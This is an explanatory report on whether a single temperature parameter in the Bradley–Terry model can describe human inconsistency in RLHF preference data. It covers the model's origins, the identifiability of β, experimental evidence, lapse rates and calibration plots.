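# Can a temperature parameter describe human inconsistency in preference data?

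## Comparisons, reward scores and the temperature

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when they cannot write what they want as a formula. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most readers can say which of two summaries is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two papers from 2011 and describes its uses in robotics, games, image generation and language models.

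People make errors when they compare options, and they do not all agree, so learning from their comparisons requires an assumption about how the answers go wrong. The usual assumption is that people err at random but pick the better option more often as the difference in quality grows. The formula for this has one parameter, the temperature. Psychologists and economists used this formula for decades before AI researchers adopted it.

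### From comparisons to a reward model

A person, called the evaluator, sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. Each record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Datasets range from tens of labels to millions. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, representing how good the response is. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the network is a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) and developers keep only its output at the last token of the response. Finally, they train the AI system to produce responses with high rewards.

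Evaluators supply choices and never a score, so something has to connect the two. The simplest link treats each choice as a constraint: if the evaluator picked A, then A's reward is at least as high as B's. That works for an evaluator who never errs. With real data it breaks down almost at once. If 95 evaluators out of 100 pick A and five pick B, only a tie between A and B satisfies all hundred constraints, which is plainly the wrong lesson to draw. What the developer needs is a rule for how probable each answer is, given the rewards. That rule is the noise model, and the usual one is

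P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and their difference is the reward gap. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The factor β is the inverse temperature, and the temperature is 1/β. (It describes the evaluator, and has nothing to do with the "temperature" setting that controls how varied a language model's output is.) With β at 0 every answer is a coin flip. As β grows without limit the formula turns back into the hard constraint. In between it gives these rates of correct choice:

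| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

Under the formula, the odds of a correct choice are e raised to the power of β times the gap. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 1.6 when β = 0.5. Halving β has the same effect as halving every gap, so choices alone cannot determine both β and the scale of the reward, and most reward modelling sets β to 1.

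The developer then fits the network by finding the rewards that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. This means computing a penalty for each record, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), and adjusting the network to lower the total. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for reward modelling from pairwise data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it is logistic regression on reward differences.

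Suppose the current rewards put A ahead of B by 2, so that the formula gives A an 88% chance of being chosen. A label for A then carries a penalty of 0.13, and a label for B carries one of 2.13. Each label pushes the two rewards apart or together with a force equal to the probability the formula gave the other answer, which is 0.12 for a label for A and 0.88 for a label for B. A label for B therefore pushes about seven times as hard as a label for A, and the pushes balance when 88 out of 100 evaluators choose A. A different noise model would weight the same labels differently and lead to a different gap between the rewards.

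The fitted scores also predict results for pairs that nobody compared. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then with β = 1 each gap in score is 1. The gap between A and C is therefore 2, and the formula predicts that A beats C 88% of the time.

### Where the formula comes from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that one person, shown the same pair on successive occasions, gives different answers. He concluded that an object does not produce a fixed impression. A handwriting specimen looks somewhat better on one occasion and somewhat worse on another, and the impressions spread in a bell curve around a typical value. The observer calls A better whenever A's impression happens to be the higher of the two at that moment. Thurstone's law recovers the distance between two typical values from the proportion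 of answers each way:

S₁ − S₂ = x √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, and x is the point on the standard bell curve that matches the observed proportion. σ₁ and σ₂ (not the logistic function here) are the spreads of the two impressions, and ρ is the correlation between them. Thurstone gave five versions of the law, with progressively stronger assumptions. The last, Case V, assumes that all spreads are equal and the impressions are uncorrelated, which simplifies the law to S₁ − S₂ = 1.41x in units of the common spread. If 84% of judgments favor one specimen over another, x is about 1 and the two are about 1.41 spreads apart. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal spreads to be the most useful.

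Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952. In their model, each item has a positive score p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each score as e^r gives the formula above with β = 1, so AI papers usually call that formula the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s for tournament results. Chess ratings use the same curve, and a player 200 Elo points ahead has an expected score of about 76%.

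In 1959, Duncan Luce derived Bradley and Terry's rule in a different way, from the axiom that the relative odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If every option has some chance of being picked, the axiom implies that each option's probability of being picked from a set of any size is proportional to a fixed value for that option. With two options, this is their rule. The economist Daniel McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce when he built the logit models that economists now use to predict choices between discrete alternatives.

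### Two justifications

One common argument for the logistic curve uses Thurstone's model with a different bell curve. Each option gets its true value plus a random disturbance, independent of the other option's, and the evaluator picks whichever total is higher. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities follow the logistic formula exactly, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain. The temperature is then the width of the disturbances, measured on the scale of the reward.

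There is no special psychological reason to assume that the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution. Normal disturbances give Thurstone's Case V, whose curve has a similar S shape. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* proves that, for choices between two options, distributions other than the Gumbel also produce exactly the logistic probabilities, so a good logistic fit would not show which distribution the disturbances follow. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that a compelling reason for the logistic form is convenience, since it gives closed-form expressions for the probability and its gradient. The argument does depend on the disturbances being independent and equally wide for every option, which is a substantive assumption about people.

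The other argument comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They picture a person who settles for good enough, whose choices earn less than the best available reward by an average of ε. Many patterns of choice have that average, and Jeon and colleagues select the one with maximum entropy, which assumes nothing more about how the person errs. By a standard theorem, this is the formula above, extended to any number of options. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β. β goes to infinity as ε shrinks to zero, equals zero when ε is the average shortfall of random choice, and turns negative for larger ε, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option.

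For pairwise comparisons, this argument is weaker than it seems. With only two options, the chance of picking the worse one must be the average shortfall ε divided by the gap, so maximum entropy adds nothing. Any rate of correct choice on a single pair matches some β. The formula restricts the choice rates only if β is the same across pairs, and the derivation covers one set of options at a time. An evaluator with β = 1 has an average shortfall of 0.27 on a pair with a gap of 1 but only 0.07 on a pair with a gap of 4. Holding the shortfall at 0.27 on both pairs would require a β of 1 on the first and about 0.66 on the second. A common β does follow if the constraint applies to the average shortfall over a whole batch of comparisons, but that assumption would then need support.

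Maximum entropy is a sensible rule for someone with no other information about human error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that psychologists have plenty of such information, since people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, including framing effects, anchoring and loss aversion.

### Mistake, inconsistency and disagreement

"Noise" in preference data covers at least three things. A mistake is an answer that goes against the evaluator's own standard. For example, someone who wants accurate summaries might pick one with an invented date because they did not notice the error. An inconsistency is a different answer from the same person to the same question, such as A on Monday and B on Thursday. A disagreement is a difference between people, such as when one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one, and neither has necessarily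 made a mistake.

An evaluator can be consistently wrong, for example by overlooking an invented date every time. An evaluator who judges the same pair differently on two occasions made a mistake on one of them, unless the options were tied or the evaluator's standard changed in between.

Thurstone's work already contains all three. His law applied first to one observer's fluctuating answers. Applying it to a group whose members each judge once required a separate assumption, which Thurstone thought safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. *Three Psychophysical Laws* also insists that the proportions in the law count similar judgements, not correct ones, because something like handwriting has no outside measure of correctness.

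A typical preference dataset does not distinguish between wavering, disagreement and mistakes. Suppose 100 evaluators each judge a pair once, and 70 choose A. Each evaluator might waver and choose A with 70% probability. Or 70 might firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. Or all 100 might prefer A by their own standards, but 30 missed a false statement in B. With β = 1, the fitted reward gap is 0.85 in every case. Asking the same evaluators again would separate the first two cases, since waverers would repeat their answer only 58% of the time and people with firm preferences would always repeat theirs. It would not identify people who miss the same false statement twice.

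### Six claims

Few people who use the formula believe it literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss, not as a claim that human values are scalar or logistic. That is a reasonable defence, but the fitting procedure still treats the answers as if they came from the formula, so the size and direction of the formula's error matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, reward is a single scalar, answers depend only on the reward difference, and answers are independent across pairs, with no annotator effects. It says that these assumptions often fail in practice.

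The single-temperature model assumes that one β and one reward function describe every evaluator, pair and occasion. Dividing this assumption into six claims makes it easier to compare with data.

1. Errors follow a logistic curve in the reward gap and vanish when the gap is large. With β = 1, an evaluator errs about once in 400 comparisons at a gap of 6 and about once in 22,000 at a gap of 10. Christiano and colleagues dropped this claim in their 2017 work on learning from human preferences, where they assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time. That leaves an error rate of at least 5% however large the gap.

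2. Pairs with equal gaps are equally hard. Two short poems on one theme and a poem set against a legal memo should produce the same error rate if the gap is the same. Thurstone's full law does not require this. In his terms, two specimens 1.41 spreads apart give 84% correct choices when their impressions vary independently, and 92% when the impressions rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.5.

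3. Repeated answers are independent draws at a fixed rate. An evaluator who is right 73% of the time on some pair should give the same answer twice on 61% of repeats, whatever they remember of the first occasion and however tired they are by the second.

4. One reward and one β serve all evaluators. People neither want different things nor differ in how carefully they judge.

5. Evaluators compare the quantity the designer has in mind. The formula uses the same r for what evaluators respond to and for what the designer wants the system to pursue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two ways for these to part: an evaluator may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward confidence in an answer that is wrong.

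6. The better option is always chosen more often than not. This is weaker than the first claim and could survive its failure, because any curve that rises with the gap and treats the two options symmetrically has the property. It is also what makes it worthwhile to ask more people. If each of three evaluators is independently right 73% of the time, their majority is right 82% of the time, and larger panels do better still. Where most people pick the worse option, a larger panel only makes the wrong answer more certain.

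## What a fitted temperature measures

An evaluator's answers alone cannot reveal β, which researchers often call the rationality parameter, as if it were a trait of the evaluator. The answers do not separate β from the scale of the reward. If an evaluator picks A over B 88% of the time, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) are about 2, which the formula sets equal to β times the reward gap between A and B. A gap of 2 with β = 1 fits, but so does a gap of 20 with β = 0.1, and collecting more comparisons would not show which pair is right.

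The same holds for choices from longer lists. Bengs and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Preselection Bandits*, study a system, such as a search engine, that shows a user a short list and learns from what the user picks. Each item has a positive utility v, and the chance that the user picks it is proportional to v^γ, where γ is the user's "degree of preciseness". With v = e^r, this is the Bradley–Terry formula extended to lists, with γ in place of β. They note that once the largest score is set to 1, choices determine the scores v^γ, but not v and γ separately. Anyone who wants the utilities has to assume a value for γ.

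Most developers likewise fix β in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed β as still the usual practice. Fixing β doesn't worsen a neural reward model's fit, because the network can adjust the scale of its outputs instead. If evaluators are twice as consistent as β = 1 implies, the outputs spread over twice the range.

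If a developer assumes the same β for every evaluator, the fitted reward gaps reflect how consistent each evaluator is as well as the difference in quality. Suppose evaluator X has a β of 2 and evaluator Y has a β of 0.5, and they judge different pairs, each with a true gap of 1. X picks the better option 88% of the time and Y picks it 62% of the time. A developer who assumes β = 1 for both will fit gaps of 2 and 0.5, a fourfold difference between pairs whose true gaps are equal.

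The scale also matters when someone wants to average rewards or weigh them against something else. In Bengs and Hüllermeier's problem, the best list is the one with the highest average utility of the item picked. In their example, five items are worth 1, 0.681, 0.572, 0.543 and 0.171. At γ = 1, the best list of three contains the top two items and the worst one, which acts as a decoy because the user seldom picks it and so picks the best item more often. This list scores 0.806, against 0.795 for the top three. If we assume γ = 2 for the same choices, the inferred utilities become the square roots of the old ones, and the recommendation changes to the top three, which win narrowly by 0.885 to 0.882.

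Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a noisy evaluator can be more informative than a perfect one. A perfect evaluator's answers only rank the options, and most of the information about how far apart they are comes from errors. A noisy evaluator's error rate shows that distance only if it falls as the gap widens in the way the formula assumes.

### The other β

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Papers on DPO also use β for its main setting, which is the weight on a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers subtract this penalty from the reward because they usually want a model that earns high rewards without changing too much. This report calls that weight λ to distinguish it from the evaluator's β. A high λ keeps the trained model close to its starting point, whereas a high β means that the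 evaluator makes few errors.

The two are easy to confuse because they occupy the same place in the formula. Under the penalty, the ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ). Let d be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of A more than that of B. Then d equals the reward gap divided by λ, and putting this into the choice formula gives

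P(A over B) = σ(βλd).

Standard DPO assumes β = 1, so the coefficient of d is just the penalty weight λ. Without that assumption, the coefficient is βλ. A coefficient of 0.1 could then mean β = 1 with a penalty weight of 0.1, or β = 0.5 with a penalty weight of 0.2. DPO therefore has the same ambiguity as reward modelling, and tuning the coefficient until the model performs well does not measure how reliable the evaluators were.

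### Getting β from outside information

Researchers can measure β itself only if they supply the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues do this with a calibration task, giving people a scoring rule and asking them to choose by it. When one option is worth 2 points more and people pick it on 73% of trials, β is 0.5 per point. This value depends on the unit, since counting in half-points would double the gap and halve β.

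Calibration suits games with points. It seems hard to apply to poems or medical advice, where nobody knows the true scores, and Kaufmann and colleagues judge it infeasible for most tasks. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that how to obtain β in practice remains an open question. They suggest fitting β while averaging over all the rewards a person might have, but the assumed range of rewards would then set the scale of β. Calibration also assumes that people are as reliable when applying someone else's scoring rule as when using their own judgement.

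The ratio of two evaluators' β values is easier to estimate than the values themselves. If both evaluators share one reward function and judge the same pair, their log-odds are β₁ and β₂ times the reward gap, so dividing one by the other cancels the gap. For example, an evaluator who picks A 88% of the time has log-odds of 2 and one who picks A 73% of the time has log-odds of 1, so the first has twice the β of the second. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) builds on this. It estimates the utilities of the items and the relative rationality of several trainers together, from the trainers' choices alone and without calibration data. The paper also analyses how assuming equal rationality distorts the utilities, and it reports better performance in a task where an agent uses the learned utilities as its rewards.

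This assumes that all evaluators share one reward function. Someone who prefers short answers, in a group that prefers thorough ones, will often contradict the others and get a low or even negative β while applying their own standard perfectly. The assumption is testable because the ratio between two evaluators must be the same on every pair. If the two evaluators above both picked C over D 73% of the time, their ratio on that pair would be 1 instead of 2, and no two values of β could fit both pairs. Researchers have since estimated a separate reliability for each evaluator in language data, where shared standards are much less certain.

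### The case for fitting β

Ghosal and colleagues make the main experimental case for taking β seriously. They simulated people giving three types of feedback on routes through a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where each of four colours has a set value. In a demonstration, the person steers through the grid. In a comparison, the person says which of two routes is better. In an emergency stop, the person watches a robot follow a route and chooses when to halt it. The formula covers all three because each is a choice among options: the possible moves, the two routes or the possible stopping times.

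Ghosal and colleagues fitted β separately for each type of feedback. They drew four random calibration rewards, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They then collected five pieces of feedback on an unknown reward and used the fitted β to infer that reward. Their main measure was regret, which is 0 if an agent trained on the inferred reward does as well as one trained on the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

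When the simulated people followed the formula, the procedure recovered β with a mean error of about 0.05 for each type. Inference with the fitted β did about as well as with the true β. Inference that assumed β = 1 did much worse when the people were noisier than β = 1 implies.

Setting β too high was more harmful than setting it too low. Suppose someone once chooses the worse option from a pair whose rewards differ by 2. The formula gives that mistake a probability of 12% if β = 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 if β = 5. At the higher value, fitting will favor some other reward that makes the mistake a correct choice. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also prove that if the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β. They advise choosing a lower β when its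 value is uncertain.

That advice has limits, because at β = 0 every reward fits equally well and the system learns nothing. Guessing low also left the inferred reward values further from the true ones, even though the resulting behaviour was about as good. The harm from guessing high depends on the rewards having a fixed overall size. In the experiment, the squares of each candidate reward's four colour values summed to 1, so the rewards could not shrink to compensate for an inflated β. A neural reward model can shrink its outputs freely, so the result should carry over only where something else constrains the scale, such as a penalty on large rewards or a single reward that has to fit several types of feedback at once.

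Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people undervalued later rewards, "extremal" people attended mostly to the most intense moments of a route, and optimistic or pessimistic people misjudged how likely good outcomes were. A fitted β gave lower regret than β = 1 on demonstrations from myopic and extremal people. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β did not help when people were optimistic, and it made little difference when the feedback was emergency stops from myopic people.

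The improvement seems to come mostly from trusting biased people less. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5 for myopic demonstrations, the advantage of fitting shrank, and when they raised it to 5, the advantage grew. A lower β keeps the system from drawing confident conclusions from bad choices, but it doesn't specify the direction of the bias.

There is much less evidence from real people. Seven participants gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five scoring rules. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of the rules and tested it on the fifth, for a total of 35 trials. They deliberately made demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having players keep sliding in the last direction if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and saw a count of the steps each route spent on each colour.

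| Feedback | p-value, fitted β against β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| System chooses the type of feedback | 0.0001 |

Fitting β thus brought no significant gain for comparisons, the kind of feedback in preference data. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to participants' almost perfect answers, which left few errors for β to account for. The comparisons were unusually easy, with a known scoring rule and the relevant counts on the screen. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not fully independent. The study shows that β can matter when people struggle with an interface, but not whether fitting it would improve a reward model trained on judgements of essays.

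The strongest result was for a system that chooses which type of feedback to request. Here β affects both how the system interprets an answer and which question it asks. In simulations that used the same β for every type of feedback, demonstrations were most informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when people were noisy. A demonstration offers many possible choices, and a noisy person will often make one that reveals little about the reward, whereas a comparison can limit the choice to two options that differ in a useful way.

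In this setting, guessing too low a β can do a lot of harm. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, and the default of 1 led the system to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Using the correct β to choose questions mattered a great deal there. When the default was too high for every type of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, using the correct β to interpret answers mattered more.

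These results also make it hard to think of β as a personal trait. A value of β describes a person doing a particular task with a particular interface. The same seven people were close to perfect at comparisons and much worse at demonstrations, largely because of the controls. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a paper on software for collecting human feedback, proposes measuring β across user groups, tasks and phases of training. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that fatigue might also change β.

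### Different errors with the same β

A fitted β also averages over all the reasons people err. The most probable β for a set of calibration pairs is the one at which the formula predicts the evaluator's actual average shortfall in reward. Two evaluators with the same average shortfall on the same pairs get the same β, however different their errors are.

Suppose three hypothetical evaluators judge a calibration set in which half the pairs have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of 4. The first follows the formula. The second carelessly gives a random answer about 14% of the time and otherwise makes no errors. The third makes no errors on pairs with a gap of 1, but always gets the same 8.5% of the pairs with a gap of 4 wrong.

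| Evaluator | Errors at gap 1 | Errors at gap 4 | Average shortfall | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the formula | 26.9% | 1.8% | 0.17 | 1 |
| Careless | 6.8% | 6.8% | 0.17 | 1 |
| Blind spot | 0% | 8.5% | 0.17 | 1 |

All three evaluators have a β of 1, and with enough data the estimate would be very precise. Yet on pairs with a gap of 10, where the formula predicts almost no errors, the careless evaluator would still get 6.8% wrong. A precise or reasonable-looking β is therefore not evidence that errors are of the kind the formula assumes. Checking that requires examining the individual error rates that the average combines.

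A model can fit the whole pattern of choices closely without recovering the reward accurately. For their most myopic simulated people, Ghosal and colleagues found that the fitted β hardly varied between rewards and that the formula could match the biased behaviour closely. The model met the usual standards, but it still recovered the reward less well than an exact model of the bias did. Many different rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well, so the data could not identify the true one.

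One response is to give each comparison its own β. Horter and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the probability that an evaluator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. They lower β towards 0 as that probability rises. They tested this on questions designed to trigger such biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. They report that the resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment.

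When three out of four labels favour the biased answer, any positive β shared by all the labels gives that answer the higher reward, and lowering β only widens the gap. If the correct labels keep a β of 1, the correct answer gets the higher reward only when the biased labels have a β below one third. Using separate values requires first sorting the labels into biased and unbiased, which cannot be done from the choices alone. In this method the language model sorts them, but it sometimes got the direction of a bias backwards. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to correct it.

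## How often people err as the quality gap grows

A fitted β averages over easy and hard pairs, so testing the formula requires error rates at each size of gap. The first of the six claims predicts that errors become rarer as the gap grows and almost disappear when it is large. There is fairly good evidence that errors become rarer, but it is much more doubtful that they almost disappear. The second prediction matters because the standard fitting procedure is very sensitive to errors on easy pairs.

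### Errors become rarer

The most direct test uses pairs whose true quality gap is known. Simulated robot tasks provide such pairs because their scoring rules give each clip of behaviour a return, or total reward. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with returns in tasks such as making a simulated cheetah run. Labellers watched two 1.5-second clips and chose the one that better met a written goal. The instructions were detailed and covered how to break ties between clips with similar speeds, so the errors probably reflect what people could see more than what they valued. Labellers judged 60 pairs at each size of return difference, and their labels matched the returns less often as the difference shrank, as the formula predicts.

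The labellers were the researchers, who knew the tasks well, and Mu and colleagues do not state how many took part. Sixty labels per return difference are also too few to measure a low error rate on easy pairs. If people erred on 5% of these pairs, 60 labels would contain three errors on average, but would contain none about one time in 20. If they erred on 2.5%, 60 labels would contain no errors more than one time in five. The experiment therefore supports an error rate that falls as the return difference grows, but does not show whether it reaches zero.

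Nobody knows the true quality gap between two chatbot responses, so developers often ask annotators how much better the preferred one is. Meta's paper on its Llama 2 language models (2023) describes over a million comparisons in which annotators also rated how strongly they preferred the response they chose. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, and checked how often each predicted the annotators' choices on held-out pairs.

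| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

These figures measure agreement between a model and a person, so they include the model's mistakes, which can be frequent. On the helpfulness pairs rated "significantly better", the safety model agreed with the same annotators only 64.6% of the time. But *Llama 2* also reports that human annotators agreed with each other more often on more distinct pairs.

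The 94.3% figure puts a rough limit on careless answers. As long as the model is right more often than wrong, random slips by annotators can only add to the disagreement, so slips caused wrong answers on at most 5.7% of these pairs. Since a random answer is right half the time, at most about 11% of the answers were random. This limit covers only answers marked "significantly better", and a careless annotator might well have clicked a weaker rating.

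Stated strength is also an imperfect measure of the gap. An evaluator who misreads a response will probably get both the choice and the rating wrong. People also use the scale differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents 40,476 graded human comparisons, in which annotators from one vendor gave strong ratings more often and those from another hedged more. The paper suggests that the vendors' explicit or implicit training may explain the difference. A rating of "much better" could therefore reflect a smaller gap when it comes from one vendor than when it comes from the other. Response time is an alternative measure, but *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that converting times into strengths by one fixed formula requires strong assumptions about how the two are related.

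*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a better check on the HelpSteer3 data, which tests whether the strength of the other annotators' ratings predicts one annotator's withheld answer. Among records where the others all preferred the same response, stronger ratings predicted more agreement, and at middle and high strengths the withheld annotator agreed every time. This is some evidence against frequent slips, since if 10% of answers were random, annotators should have disagreed about 5% of the time. But the check leaves out records where the remaining annotators were split, and any cleaning of the data before release would also have raised agreement.

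Another small dataset gives a less clear result. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 34 of 46 cases where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 where they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance in samples this small. About a quarter of the strong preferences changed, although a repeat answer of "about the same" also counted as a change.

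### Why calibration plots cannot settle the question

AI developers often check the logistic curve with a calibration plot. They group held-out pairs by the difference between the reward model's two scores, and plot how often people chose the higher-scored response in each group. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the logistic curve. For example, when the scores differ by 2, people choose the higher-scored response 88% of the time.

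*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, contains an influential plot of this kind. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. Accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. The paper gives three reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two good responses tend to have similar scores.

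The calibration plot supports the logistic formula less strongly than it seems to, because the scores are not an independent measure of quality. Training sets them to make the formula fit. The best-fitting gap for a pair is the log-odds of people's choices, whatever produced those choices. Suppose two responses have a true gap of 8 and people carelessly pick the worse one 5% of the time. With β = 1, the formula predicts an error about once in 3,000 comparisons. A flexible reward model will fit a gap of 2.94, which corresponds to 95% agreement. The pair then lies exactly on the curve in the plot, even though people err about 150 times as often as the formula predicts for the true gap.

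If human agreement stayed near 95% even when a reward model's scores differed by 5 or 6, that could be a sign of lapses, but a model that had overfitted its training data would also be overconfident in this way. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrates published reward models for possible overconfidence by replacing each predicted probability with the rate observed among similar predictions, and finds a better match afterwards. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023), a standard reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons was less well calibrated than the paper's proposed alternative. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) found that accuracy rose with score difference for summaries. If calibration depends this much on how a network was trained, it is weak evidence about the people who labeled the data.

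Other standard metrics can also miss problems with labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators failed to notice when their preferences had been swapped, and that training reward models on the unstable labels caused no visible change in the usual evaluation metrics.

### Lapses and trembles

A lapse is an answer unrelated to the options, such as a slip of the mouse or a click by someone who has stopped reading. The simplest way to add lapses to the formula is to assume that the evaluator answers at random with probability λ and otherwise follows the logistic curve:

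P(better option chosen) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(βΔ).

Here Δ is the reward gap and λ is the lapse rate, the share of answers given at random. This λ is unrelated to the penalty weight in DPO. As the gap grows, the error rate falls towards λ/2 but never below it, because half of the random answers are right by chance. A lapse rate of 10% therefore causes errors on 5% of even the easiest pairs.

Psychologists who study perception have long used a model of this form. Someone asked which of two lights is brighter will occasionally blink or press the wrong key, even when the difference is obvious. Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill showed in 2001 that a few such lapses can badly bias the estimated curve if the fitting procedure assumes there are none. Economists call such a lapse a "tremble". In 1994 David Harless and Colin Camerer compared theories of choice between gambles by assuming that people depart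 from their true preference at a constant rate, however much better one gamble is. Graham Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Robert Sugden (2002) combined trembles with models in which choices also vary for other reasons, which is closer to the formula above.

The following table shows what happens when evaluators have β = 1 and a lapse rate of 10%, but a developer who knows the true quality gaps fits β without allowing for lapses.

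| Gap | Errors without lapses | Errors with 10% lapses | β fitted from pairs with this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 0.37 |

For example, people choose the better option 93.4% of the time when the quality gap is 4. The log-odds are 2.65, and dividing by 4 gives a β of 0.66. The log-odds cannot exceed 2.94 however large the gap is, so the fitted β keeps falling as the gap grows.

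Fitting one β to all the data hides this. If equal numbers of pairs have gaps of 1, 4 and 8, the best single value is about 0.51, which overstates errors on close calls and understates them on easy ones. It predicts errors on 37% of the pairs with a gap of 1, where people err on 29%, and on 1.6% of the pairs with a gap of 8, where people err on 5%.

A fitted β that falls with the gap is therefore a sign of lapses, but it can have other causes. Pairs with equal gaps may differ in difficulty, or people may perceive large differences as smaller than they are. If evaluators never lapse but respond to the square root of the gap, the fitted β falls from 1 at a gap of 1 to 0.35 at a gap of 8, where they err 5.6% of the time. Without data from larger gaps, they would be hard to distinguish from evaluators who lapse 10% of the time. Very easy pairs are the most informative about lapses, because at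 a gap of 64 the evaluators who never lapse would err about once in 3,000 comparisons, while those who do would still err once in 20.

Many datasets contain few pairs with a large quality gap, partly because some systems choose hard pairs to ask about. A common method trains several reward models and asks people about the pairs on which the models disagree most. Mu and colleagues prove, under simple assumptions, that this method tends to select pairs with similar returns. In their tests, a simulated evaluator that could not distinguish similar returns could judge only 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen this way, depending on the task.

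Researchers who test algorithms on simulated evaluators have used very different error curves:

- Mu and colleagues assign a random label when two returns are nearly equal and a correct label otherwise, so large gaps produce no errors at all.
- *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a "mistake" evaluator that mislabels a random 10% of pairs, whatever the gap.
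- *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) draws most labels from the logistic formula and then flips each one with a fixed probability, alongside other distortions.

Flipping labels is mathematically the same as adding lapses at twice the rate. A 10% chance of a flipped label matches a lapse rate of 20%, because only half of all lapses produce a wrong answer.

### How often evaluators lapse

Lapses entered modern reward learning through *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people have a constant probability of error, which does not fall to zero when the difference between two options becomes extreme. They trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on contractors' comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. The contractors judged several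 hundred to several thousand pairs for each task, taking three to five seconds over an average pair. The paper lists the 10% assumption among several changes that had helped in early experiments, but Christiano and colleagues did not estimate the figure from the contractors' answers.

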